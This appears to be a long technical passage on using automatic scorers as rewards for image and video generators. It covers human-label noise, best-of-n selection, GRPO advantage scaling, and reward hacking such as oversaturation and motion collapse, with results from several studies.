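Human judgements are noisy, but a developer can measure the noise and allow for it. In *UniGenBench++*, Gemini agreed with people least on the kinds of requirement where people agreed least with one another. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on logical reasoning and 94% on style, while Gemini matched the majority 80% of the time on logical reasoning and 90% on style. Wang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of Gemini's 168 disagreements with the majority to borderline visual evidence and an eighth to subjective or vague criteria. In many of those cases it isn't clear that Gemini was wrong.

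Because human ratings are noisy, a scorer can correlate with an annotator more strongly than two annotators correlate with each other. Independent errors lower the correlation between two annotators, just as they do between two scorers. If two annotators correlate at 0.5, a scorer that measured alignment without error would correlate with either of them at $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. A scorer that exceeds 0.5 is therefore not necessarily a better judge than people.

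Dropping disputed items makes agreement look better, but it also changes which items are tested. Zhang and colleagues excluded ratings that differed by more than two points and reported a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.75 for the rest. It's better to report results for all items first, then for the undisputed ones.

More annotators won't help if they all rate attractive pictures too highly for alignment. Asking about alignment and appeal separately doesn't always prevent this. In *JoLT*'s user study, the answers about prompt match and artistic appeal were nearly the same. Marjit and colleagues' results also suggest that image quality may influence alignment ratings. Their evaluator gives alignment and image quality equal weight, and its larger version has the highest rank correlation with human ratings on five of the seven datasets. But it was also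 trained differently from its rivals, so the result doesn't prove that quality influenced the ratings.

A developer can check whether overall alignment ratings partly measure looks by taking pictures in which annotators ticked every requirement and seeing whether those ratings still rise with quality ratings. If they do, the checklist is the safer label. An annotator's taste in lighting is less likely to affect the answer to "Is the mug to the left of the book?" than the answer to "How well does this match the prompt?" The fixed-image test is another check, because a scorer that agrees well with annotators but fails it has probably learned what they find attractive.

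## Using a scorer as a reward for an image generator

A developer who generates 16 pictures for a prompt and keeps the one scorer A rates highest will usually raise the scores from scorer B as well. How much B's scores rise depends on how strongly the two scorers correlate on pictures of that kind. The same reasoning gives a rough forecast of how tuning the generator on A will affect B's scores, but the forecast becomes less accurate as tuning moves the generator further from its original outputs.

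### What selection on one scorer does to another

Rescale each scorer's results for a prompt so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call them $z_A$ and $z_B$. If the relation between them is linear with correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[z_B\mid z_A]=\rho\,z_A,\qquad \text{expected gain on B}=\rho\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. At 0.245, the mean correlation between alignment scores in *JoLT*, best-of-16 therefore raises A by 1.77 standard deviations and B by only 0.43. Generating 64 candidates instead adds just 0.14 to the gain on B.

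These are averages, and the chosen picture would still score below B's average about one time in three. Some of the shortfall may also come from error in B. If half of B's variance is error, the gain in the quantity B is meant to measure is 0.61 of that quantity's standard deviation.

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report results that can test the linear rule in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. They ran the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 200 varied prompts, with a budget of about 96 candidates per prompt, and used a different scorer each time to select images. One scorer rated aesthetics without using the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash also rated the selected images out of 100.

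| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |

If the rule holds, the correlation between A and B equals the gain in B from selecting by A, divided by the gain in B from selecting by B. Swapping the two scorers should give the same value. For the aesthetic score and CLIPScore, the two values are -0.18 and -0.19. For the aesthetic score and ImageReward, both are 0.03. For CLIPScore and ImageReward, they are 0.41 and 0.27, a gap that rounding could largely explain. The linear rule therefore seems to work reasonably well for selection, even with nearly 100 candidates.

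Selecting pictures by one score can lower their results on another, which Ma and colleagues call "verifier hacking". They point out that the loss stays small, at around 2%, because the original generator could have produced every chosen picture. Gemini's rating rose whichever scorer was used to select the pictures, but that rating averages five qualities, including originality and emotional resonance, and only one is accuracy to the prompt.

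A second test, on prompts about colours, shapes, counts and positions, is more informative about alignment. Selecting by the aesthetic score lowered the texture result from 0.629 to 0.583, while selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.736 and did best in all six categories. Part of ImageReward's lead may come from a shared model, since it builds on BLIP and a BLIP model also checks colour, shape and texture. But an unrelated object detector checks positions, and ImageReward also raised that result, from 0.243 to 0.315. ImageReward can barely distinguish left from right when the picture is fixed, so it probably helped by selecting pictures in which both objects were present and recognisable.

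People also preferred pictures selected by ImageReward in early tests. In the 2023 paper *ImageReward*, three annotators compared the pictures that different scorers ranked highest in sets of 9, 25 and 64. They preferred ImageReward's selections to random ones 77.1% of the time on average, and to CLIP's 69.3% of the time.

### Why the forecast fails further out

Tuning can raise a score much further than selection can. If A's scores are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal tuned generator for a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has an average score $t=\sigma/\beta$ standard deviations higher, so halving $\beta$ doubles the shift. Finding a picture six standard deviations above average by selection alone would take about a billion candidates, so no one can use the original generator's pictures to measure the correlation between two scorers that far out.

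The relation may bend before then, and the original correlation would give little warning. Suppose A rewards strong colour, which makes mugs and books easier to recognise up to a point and harder beyond it. Let B's average change after a shift of $t$ be

$$0.245\,t-0.03\,t^2.$$

B gains 0.37 at a shift of 2, peaks at 0.50 around a shift of 4, and falls below its starting value beyond a shift of about 8. Among the original pictures, the correlation would still be about 0.245, because a normally distributed score has no correlation with its own square.

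Two scorers that share a bias can mislead in the opposite way, because both scores can rise when alignment has not improved. Suppose scorers A and B both give higher scores for correct layout and for warm light. Their scores correlate well, and if the generator learns warm light more easily than layout, tuning on A makes every picture warmer. Both scores then rise while the mug stays on the wrong side.

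*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects in single pictures. The method leaves the generator's weights fixed. It first generates a picture as usual, recording the starting noise and the network's prediction at each step. It then adjusts the noise and predictions to raise the reward, using gradients that pass through the sampling formula but not through the generator's network. After each of ten adjustments, it reruns the steps and mixes the adjusted predictions with the network's own in the early steps. This mixing pulls the picture back towards what the generator would normally produce.

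With HPSv2 as the reward, direct optimisation raised the HPSv2 score far more than best-of-10 did. On Stable Diffusion 3, the average rose from 29.71 to 32.07 with best-of-10 and to 43.78 with direct optimisation. The table divides each scorer's gain from direct optimisation by its gain from best-of-10. If all the scores were linearly related to HPSv2, every number in a column would be the same.

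| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 (the reward) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| PickScore | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| CLIPScore | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| VQAScore | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| ImageReward | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

PickScore rose almost in proportion to HPSv2, while VQAScore and ImageReward rose little above their best-of-10 levels. Since PickScore and HPSv2 are very similar, the most likely explanation is a shared bias. VQAScore may also have had little room to rise on Stable Diffusion 3, where it started at 84 out of 100, but the pattern is the same on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it started at 70.

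The increase in HPSv2 score came with some improvement in human ratings. Two annotators rated 50 images per method from 1 to 5, with a single score for quality and alignment. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average rating was 3.00 for the original generator, 3.31 for best-of-10 and 3.60 for direct optimisation. Direct optimisation's gain over the original generator was therefore about twice that of best-of-10 in human ratings, but more than four times as large on HPSv2. The sample is small, but a developer who relied on PickScore as the held-out scorer would have expected a much larger improvement.

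Without the pull towards the generator's own predictions, PickScore looks even worse as a check. The last column below gives FID, which measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2 | PickScore | CLIPScore | VQAScore | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.48 | 20.72 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 0.015 | 135.4 |
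| Optimised, with the pull | 40.75 | 23.41 | 30.51 | 79.20 | 0.702 | 130.9 |
| Optimised, without it | 44.49 | 23.42 | 26.98 | 71.42 | -0.038 | 235.6 |

Without the pull, HPSv2 was nearly 4 points higher, but the images became visibly noisy, and CLIPScore and ImageReward fell below their starting values. PickScore was almost identical either way.

### When CLIPScore was the reward

The same study also has evidence that optimizing a score this hard is not always reward hacking. When Zhang and colleagues used CLIPScore as the reward, VQAScore rose on all three generators, and rose more than under best-of-10.

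| VQAScore | Original | Best-of-10 by CLIPScore | Direct optimisation of CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.94 | 87.35 | 88.60 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 82.60 | 85.40 | 87.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.36 | 79.47 | 83.14 |

HPSv2 and PickScore hardly changed on Stable Diffusion 3 or XL and rose slightly on 1.5, so the pictures probably didn't become much uglier. The improvement in alignment is plausible despite CLIP's weakness with positions, because CLIP can detect a missing mug or book and its score depends little on how attractive the picture is. The gain was also largest on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the three generators, which presumably leaves out objects most often.

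This evidence has limits. Direct optimisation raised CLIPScore four to six times as much as best-of-10 did, but best-of-10 still achieved 59% to 73% of direct optimisation's gain in VQAScore. The original VQAScore model also takes its image features from a CLIP encoder, so it isn't a fully independent check. Direct optimisation works on each picture separately, so a slight preference for some style can't build up as it can in tuning.

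### Repeated updates to the generator

An early comparison in *ImageReward* shows that the same scorer can help in selection and do harm in tuning. On 466 prompts from real users, people compared pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with pictures from versions tuned by four methods, all of which used ImageReward as the reward.

One of the methods, RAFT, is in effect repeated best-of-n. It generates pictures, trains the generator on those with high scores, and repeats. Its pictures beat the original generator's 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. The developers' own method, ReFL, reached 58.8%. It sends the gradient of the reward through one randomly chosen late denoising step, while also training on ordinary captioned pictures. A comparison by a method's own developers may favour it, but RAFT's decline from round to round doesn't depend on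 the comparison with ReFL.

In *ROCM*, Shekhar and Zhang (2025) traced the decline in more detail by tuning a fast generator with several strengths of KL penalty, for 10,000 iterations each. They then compared people's preference for the results with the preference that the reward model predicted. Under a strong penalty, the two nearly matched. As the penalty weakened, the predicted preference kept rising, while the real preference rose more slowly, peaked and then fell. They attribute this to the tuned generator's pictures no longer resembling those the reward model was trained on, which makes a high score weak evidence of quality.

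In the same study, tuning on HPSv2 without any penalty lowered CLIPScore from 0.254 to 0.247, but raised ImageReward from 0.023 to 0.298 and PickScore slightly. A developer who checked only the two preference-trained scorers, ImageReward and PickScore, would have seen an improvement. However, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which tunes generators on a reward computed from a diffusion model's internal representations, found that PickScore rose with the reward at first, then stalled or fell. A held-out preference scorer can therefore reveal hacking if its biases differ enough from those of the reward.

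### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, even tiny gaps count in full. Suppose four pictures for the mug prompt score 0.270, 0.271, 0.272 and 0.273. The mean is 0.2715 and the standard deviation about 0.0011, which gives advantages of

$$-1.34,\quad -0.45,\quad 0.45,\quad 1.34.$$

Scores of 0.12, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.42, which are a hundred times further apart, give exactly the same advantages.

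Small gaps between scores are common. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that CLIP and HPSv2.1 give nearly equal scores to different pictures for the same prompt, and argues that dividing by such a small spread trains the generator to make trivial improvements in the score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an "illusory advantage". Their derivation shows that a group's contribution to the gradient contains a factor of $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores within the group.

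A narrow range isn't harmful in itself. A gap of 0.003 on HPSv2's scale may mean as much as a gap of 0.3 on another scorer's. Random errors also tend to cancel over thousands of groups. The danger lies in a slight but consistent taste, as in a comparison of two groups:

- In the first group, two pictures have the mug on the correct side and score 0.28, and the other two don't and score 0.25. The advantages are 1 and -1.
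- In the second group, all four pictures have the mug on the correct side and differ only in the warmth of the light, with scores from 0.270 to 0.273. The warmest picture has an advantage of 1.34.

The update therefore favours the warmest picture in the second group more strongly than a correct picture in the first, even though the difference in score in the second group is a tenth as large. As the generator improves, more groups resemble the second one, and more of the training signal comes from taste.

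The strength of this effect depends on the code as well as the formula. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the Flow-GRPO implementation subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, plus 0.0001. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.03, the warmest picture's advantage falls to 0.05, while the correct pictures in the first group keep an advantage of 0.5. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation therefore removes most of the distortion between groups. It doesn't help if a scorer gives right and wrong pictures nearly equal scores in every group, because the correct pictures then have little lead to preserve.

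A wide spread of scores doesn't prevent reward hacking either. During tuning in *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), PickScore varied very little between pictures and HPSv3 varied widely, but the paper reports that picture quality visibly declined as these single-number rewards rose. HPSv3 is also partly insensitive to the prompt.

### HPSv2 as the reward for FLUX.1-dev

Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, generating eight pictures for each prompt at every update. When HPSv2 was the reward, its score kept rising throughout the run, but the pictures became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. They attribute HPSv2's earlier failure to the narrower range of its scores within each group of eight pictures.

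Their alternative, Pref-GRPO, asks a vision-language model which of two pictures is better and does so for every pair in the group. A picture's reward is the share of comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i\succ x_j).$$

The table compares the resulting generators. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the pictures for UniGenBench, an earlier version of UniGenBench++.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
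|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The HPSv2 row is a clear case of a shared bias. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score all rose, while scores on both alignment tests fell. On a third test, T2I-CompBench, accuracy fell from 28.0 to 22.1 on two-dimensional positions and from 61.9 to 56.3 on counting. However, shapes and textures improved on T2I-CompBench, and positions improved slightly on GenEval.

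Pref-GRPO has the best results in every column, and the dark and oversaturated styles did not appear. Replacing scores with win rates may not be the main reason, though. If a judge ranks four pictures consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalise to advantages of -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These are the same as in the example with tiny gaps, so win rates can magnify a trivial difference just as much as scores can.

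Win rates limit the reward for an outlier. If four pictures scored 0.270, 0.271, 0.272 and 0.290, the last would have an advantage of 1.73 using raw scores but only 1.34 using win rates. A picture whose score is inflated by a flaw in the scorer therefore gains no more than one that scores slightly higher than the others.

Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates to separate the effect of win rates from that of the judge. This largely removed the dark style but added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench and 0.9 on GenEval. Switching to a model that compares pictures directly added another 5.1 and 2.4 points. Win rates may account for much of the stability, but most of the improvement in alignment came from changing the judge.

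The method is fairly robust to mistakes by that judge. Reversing a random 10% of its decisions lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the scores with the other rewards. The method also takes less time than the number of comparisons might suggest. Time spent on the reward rose from 3 to 7 seconds per update with eight pictures per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16.

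### Four rewards on one generator

Hong and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of what different rewards do to the same generator. They tuned Janus-Pro, which produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards:

- HPSv2, which they call HPS;
- Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text;
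- a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt;
- the sum of HPS and Grounding DINO.

They then followed eight scorers through training. Most of the gains stayed within the family to which the reward belonged.

| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, fine-tuned judge | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours, less accurate objects and positions |
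| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects, with less variety |
| Fine-tuned judge | Fine-tuned judge | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Similar to Grounding DINO |

DeQA scores technical image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. The run on HPS alone did worst, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS gave smaller and steadier gains on both, but the images were still oversaturated.

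In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the generator began adding people that no one had requested, because the reward tended to be higher for pictures with people. It also drifted towards an anime style whenever the prompt didn't call for a photograph. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage unrequested, garbled text. Each of these changes can raise the average score on nearly any prompt, including one for a red mug beside a blue book.

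Hong and colleagues also found malformed objects in all four runs, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether scorers penalise such faults, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one intact and one malformed picture for the same prompt. For accuracy, a tie counts as half.

| Scorer | Intact picture higher | Tie | Malformed picture higher | Accuracy |
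|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA, an image-quality scorer | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

HPS and Grounding DINO have similar accuracy for different reasons. HPS always gave the two pictures different scores, but its choices were barely distinguishable from guessing. Grounding DINO usually gave them the same score, but when the scores differed, it was right 78% of the time. In GRPO, a tie between two pictures doesn't push the generator toward either one, so tuning on Grounding DINO probably fails to correct malformed objects rather than encouraging them. The aesthetic score and MANIQA are more worrying,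 because both gave the malformed picture the higher score more often than chance would explain.

Hong and colleagues also tested the tuned generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that need world knowledge, with GPT-4o as the judge. The results on alignment were more mixed than the scores tracked during training suggested. Tuning the smaller Janus-Pro on HPS raised its consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296, even though Grounding DINO and the fine-tuned judge had both given lower scores during training. The same reward lowered the larger version's consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. HPS may help a weak generator because clearer pictures are easier to recognise. In a stronger one, the gain from clarity may be too small to make up for neglecting the prompt. This explanation would need testing on other generators, but a reward that worked on a small model may not work on a large one.

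### ArtifactReward

To penalise malformed objects, Hong and colleagues built an additional reward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B without retraining the model. They ask it whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of "no":

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The wording of the question matters, so they improved it automatically using about 200 labelled pictures. In each round, a language model examined pictures that had been misclassified with the current wording, explained the mistakes and proposed new versions. The best versions advanced to the next round. The final wording mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberately surreal styles. Its accuracy of 0.80 on the artifact pairs may be too high if the labelled pictures included any of those pairs.

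In the pair of pictures for "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", only the new reward, ArtifactReward, scored the intact picture higher than the malformed one, with 0.79 against 0.44. HPS gave the malformed picture 0.290 and the intact one 0.227, and the fine-tuned judge gave them 1.0 and 0.60. Grounding DINO gave both 0.9.

Adding ArtifactReward to any of the four rewards made the generated pictures more realistic, according to GPT-4o's ratings on WISE. It also helped T2I-R1, an existing method that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, the fine-tuned judge and a question-answering model. Consistency with the prompt changed much less, as the table shows.

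| Reward | Consistency, 1B, alone | Consistency, 1B, with ArtifactReward | Consistency, 7B, alone | Consistency, 7B, with ArtifactReward | Realism, 7B, alone | Realism, 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | – | 0.434 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.416 | 0.426 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.315 | 0.445 | 0.447 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.442 | 0.467 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
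| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.334 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.466 | 0.495 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Some of the gain in realism came with a lower aesthetic rating. For the larger generator tuned on HPS, the rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582. Hong and colleagues attribute such drops to less exaggerated colour, which a developer might well consider an improvement.

ArtifactReward doesn't use the prompt, so it can't reward the generator for putting the mug on the correct side. It can still raise alignment indirectly, since a well-formed mug is easier to identify than a mangled one. But for the larger generator tuned on HPS, adding ArtifactReward recovered only about half of the lost consistency on WISE. On a second benchmark, which uses LMM4LMM's judges, prompt alignment fell from 0.542 to 0.521 with HPS alone and recovered to only 0.528 with ArtifactReward added.

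## Using a scorer as a reward for a video generator

A video generator can raise its reward in ways that an image generator can't. It can move less, because a nearly still dog is easier to keep sharp and consistent from frame to frame. It can flicker or shake the camera, which a scorer may count as motion. Or it can show the dog and the ball without the drop, which barely lowers the reward if the scorer ignores actions and their order. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on motion in generated video, calls the risk of reward hacking "especially severe" in video because the outputs are large and the feedback is sparse. A five-second clip at 16 frames a second contains 80 frames, but its reward is often a single number.

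A generator that has overfitted to its reward can also merge separate actions into one. *EasyTune* (2026), which concerns generated body movements rather than video, gives the example of a prompt for a person who squats, then stands up and moves forward. The generator may instead produce a person who moves forward while squatting. In the running example, a dog that drops the ball as it sits would similarly perform both actions, but not in the required order.

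Stillness is the best documented of these failures. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), on a video generator from the Chinese company Meituan, says that tuning on HPSv3 alone made clips more static, and shows example frames. The developers added a separate motion reward to counteract this. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that preference and visual-quality rewards can favour nearly static videos.

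### Reward up, motion down

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this failure while tuning Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open video generator. Their reward model scores latents, the compressed representation in which the generator builds a clip, so it doesn't need the finished frames. They trained the reward model on preference pairs, froze it, and tuned the generator to score higher on it. An extra loss term kept the generator close to real video data.

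| Updates | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The last three columns come from VBench. Dynamic degree is the percentage of clips that VBench counts as moving, and here it fell from 49 of the 72 clips to 20. Subject consistency compares frames with one another and rises when a clip stops moving, so it is a poor check on this kind of tuning.

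VBench was not part of the reward, so it provides independent evidence that the generator lost motion. But its dynamic degree score doesn't show whether the prompts asked for that motion, and no people judged the clips.

Even before tuning, the reward model misjudged generated clips, giving them an average score of 0.666, against 0.551 for real videos. After 1,000 updates, the averages were 0.781 for generated clips and 0.540 for real videos. Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator moving away from the videos the reward model was trained on. Judging by the starting scores, tuning also seems to have widened an existing error.

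Better preference accuracy delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Su and colleagues compared reward models built on features from four layers of the generator. Dynamic degree fell below 30% after 850 updates with the most accurate reward model, which scored 76.4% on held-out pairs, and after 290 to 510 updates with the others.

In another run with a frozen reward, dynamic degree was almost unchanged after 500 updates, at 67.06, but imaging quality had fallen from 67.91 to 60.01. A developer who checked only for lost motion would have missed the problem. Without the term that tied the generator to real data, clips blurred within about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100.

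### Updating the reward during tuning

The remedy in this study, CoRe, keeps training the last part of the reward model as the generator changes. It makes ten updates to the reward model, each on newly generated clips, before each update to the generator. If $\hat x$ is a generated clip, and $x^+$ and $x^-$ are a preferred and a less preferred real clip for the same prompt, the reward model's loss is

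$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(\hat x)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(x^-)\big).$$

The first term trains the reward model to score the generator's current output below a good real clip. With this term alone, the reward model could learn only to detect generated video. The second term prevents that by comparing two real clips, one of which may be static or unstable.

The main part of the generator's loss is $\max(0,\,r(x^+)-r(\hat x))$, where $r$ is the scorer, $x^+$ is a real clip and $\hat x$ is a generated one. This term is zero when the generated clip scores at least as high as the real one, which happened in 44% of generator updates. Another term moves the generated clip's features closer to those of the real clip, and the generator also continues its ordinary training on real videos.

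Updating the reward model isn't enough by itself. Su and colleagues also updated it while using a fixed target score of 0.9. The generator never reached that target, so training kept pushing it towards a higher score. Motion rose at first and then collapsed. The average in the table covers six VBench measures.

| Version | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
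| Original generator | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 81.38 |
| Updated reward, fixed target, 300 updates | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 | 83.60 |
| The same, 750 updates | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 | 73.42 |
| CoRe, 600 updates | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 | 84.05 |

CoRe also raised VBench's semantic score, which measures how well the content matches the prompt, from 80.10 to 82.20. This is the best evidence in the study that alignment improved. The increase in motion is less surprising because the reward model learned to give static clips lower scores and the feature term trains the generator to copy movement from real videos.

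The method did not preserve imaging quality, which ended almost as low as in the frozen run that lost its motion. The gain in the average also looks uncertain, because an appendix lists two runs with CoRe's objective at the same number of updates whose averages work out to 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original generator's. The study has no human comparisons, which would help settle whether the extra motion was worth the loss of sharpness.

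### Frozen frames and motion quality

Before tuning, a developer can check whether a scorer gives higher scores to videos with less motion. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for edited videos in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*. In one such video, a person's clothes change but the person should keep walking. They made three versions of each edited clip, all the same length but with less motion. One kept every second frame and showed it twice, another kept every fourth frame and showed it four times, and the last repeated the first frame throughout.

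The table gives average scores for edits from VE-Bench, a benchmark with 120 source videos. The last column shows how often one of the three altered versions got the highest score.

| Scorer | Original | Every second frame | Every fourth frame | Frozen | Altered version highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, motion quality | -0.65 | -0.33 | -0.33 | -0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, text alignment | -0.17 | -0.49 | -0.51 | -0.76 | 22% |
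| VideoReward, overall | -1.54 | -1.38 | -1.43 | -1.51 | 76% |
| VideoScore | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |

Random choice would select one of the altered versions 75% of the time, so VideoScore and VideoReward's overall score performed close to chance. VideoReward's motion-quality output did much worse than chance, scoring the original above the frozen clip in only 7% of cases. It may have learned to penalise distorted or jerky movement, which a frozen clip doesn't contain. The text-alignment output usually scored the original higher, which is another reason to report VideoReward's three outputs separately.

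Twenty-five raters made the same comparison, choosing the video that better carried out the instruction. Across 500 votes, they preferred the original to the version with every second frame 96% of the time, and to the version with every fourth frame 98% of the time. VideoReward's motion-quality output matched the majority's choice on only 20% and 10% of those pairs, respectively.

Agreement with people on ordinary clips did not predict these failures. Li and colleagues also tested a composite reward that combines a CLIP text score, similarity to the source video and consistency between frames. Its rank correlation with human ratings on unaltered edits was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for VideoReward, but it gave one of the altered versions the highest score 97% of the time. Removing the consistency part lowered that figure to 62%.

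### Motion collapse in a video editor

Li and colleagues then used the composite reward to tune UniVideo, a video editor, by sending gradients through its last denoising step. They measured motion with optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames. On clips that had real motion to begin with, motion fell by 61%, while the CLIP text score rose by 0.05. Over all clips, motion fell by 28%.

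The rise in the CLIP score is weak evidence that the edits followed their instructions better, because that score was part of the reward. The evidence for the loss of motion is stronger, because nothing in the reward encouraged the generator to raise the flow measure, but the sample was small. The paper reports that its own reward preserved motion better on every clip in the subset, with a sign-test p-value of 0.016, which corresponds to six clips. The raters compared deliberately altered clips, not the tuned editor's output.

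The result also depends on the generator. With CogVideoX-2b, the same composite reward raised motion by 19%, while a reward based on VideoScore's temporal consistency lowered it by 42%. Best-of-n selection from UniVideo's ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss of motion. The candidates probably didn't include any clips as still as the tuned editor's.

To stop the collapse, Li and colleagues built a reward model that receives both the frames and the differences between successive frames. They trained it to prefer original edits over versions with repeated frames, and also trained it against fake motion, made by shifting and rotating each frame at random. Without the fake-motion examples, the model correctly distinguished real from fake motion only 53% of the time, so a generator could probably have earned a higher reward by producing jittery video.

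The finished model never gave an altered VE-Bench clip the highest score, and its scores correlated with human ratings of unaltered edits at 0.57. When it served as the reward, motion changed by 1% on UniVideo's subset and 9% on CogVideoX-2b. These are good results for editing, where the source video shows how much movement to expect. A text-to-video reward has to infer this from the prompt. For example, a sleeping dog should move much less than one dropping a ball.

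### Objects without their arrangement

Rewards often combine several scores, and tuning can raise one while lowering another. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes generators that add flicker or camera shake to raise a motion score, and others that improve text alignment by producing less motion. One experiment used three outputs of VideoAlign (also called VideoReward). Motion quality rose from 0.291 to 0.302 and text alignment from -1.914 to -1.172, but visual quality fell from 3.448 to 3.412.

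The gains in that experiment show only that the generator raised its own reward. The fall in visual quality is more informative because it happened even though visual quality was part of the reward. But the fall was small, and the paper doesn't report how much it would vary between runs.

VBench is a more independent check. The next table compares fixed weights, as in the earlier method DanceGRPO, with the changing weights of TaRoS, the method Li and colleagues propose. The generator is Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, and the reward comes from either VideoAlign or the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

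| Reward and weights | Object class | Multiple objects | Spatial relationship | Human action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 74.84 | 59.14 | 68.08 | 74.00 | 79.58 |
| VideoAlign, fixed | 77.68 | 57.54 | 62.89 | 73.00 | 79.46 |
| VideoAlign, TaRoS | 76.42 | 59.73 | 67.16 | 74.00 | 79.84 |
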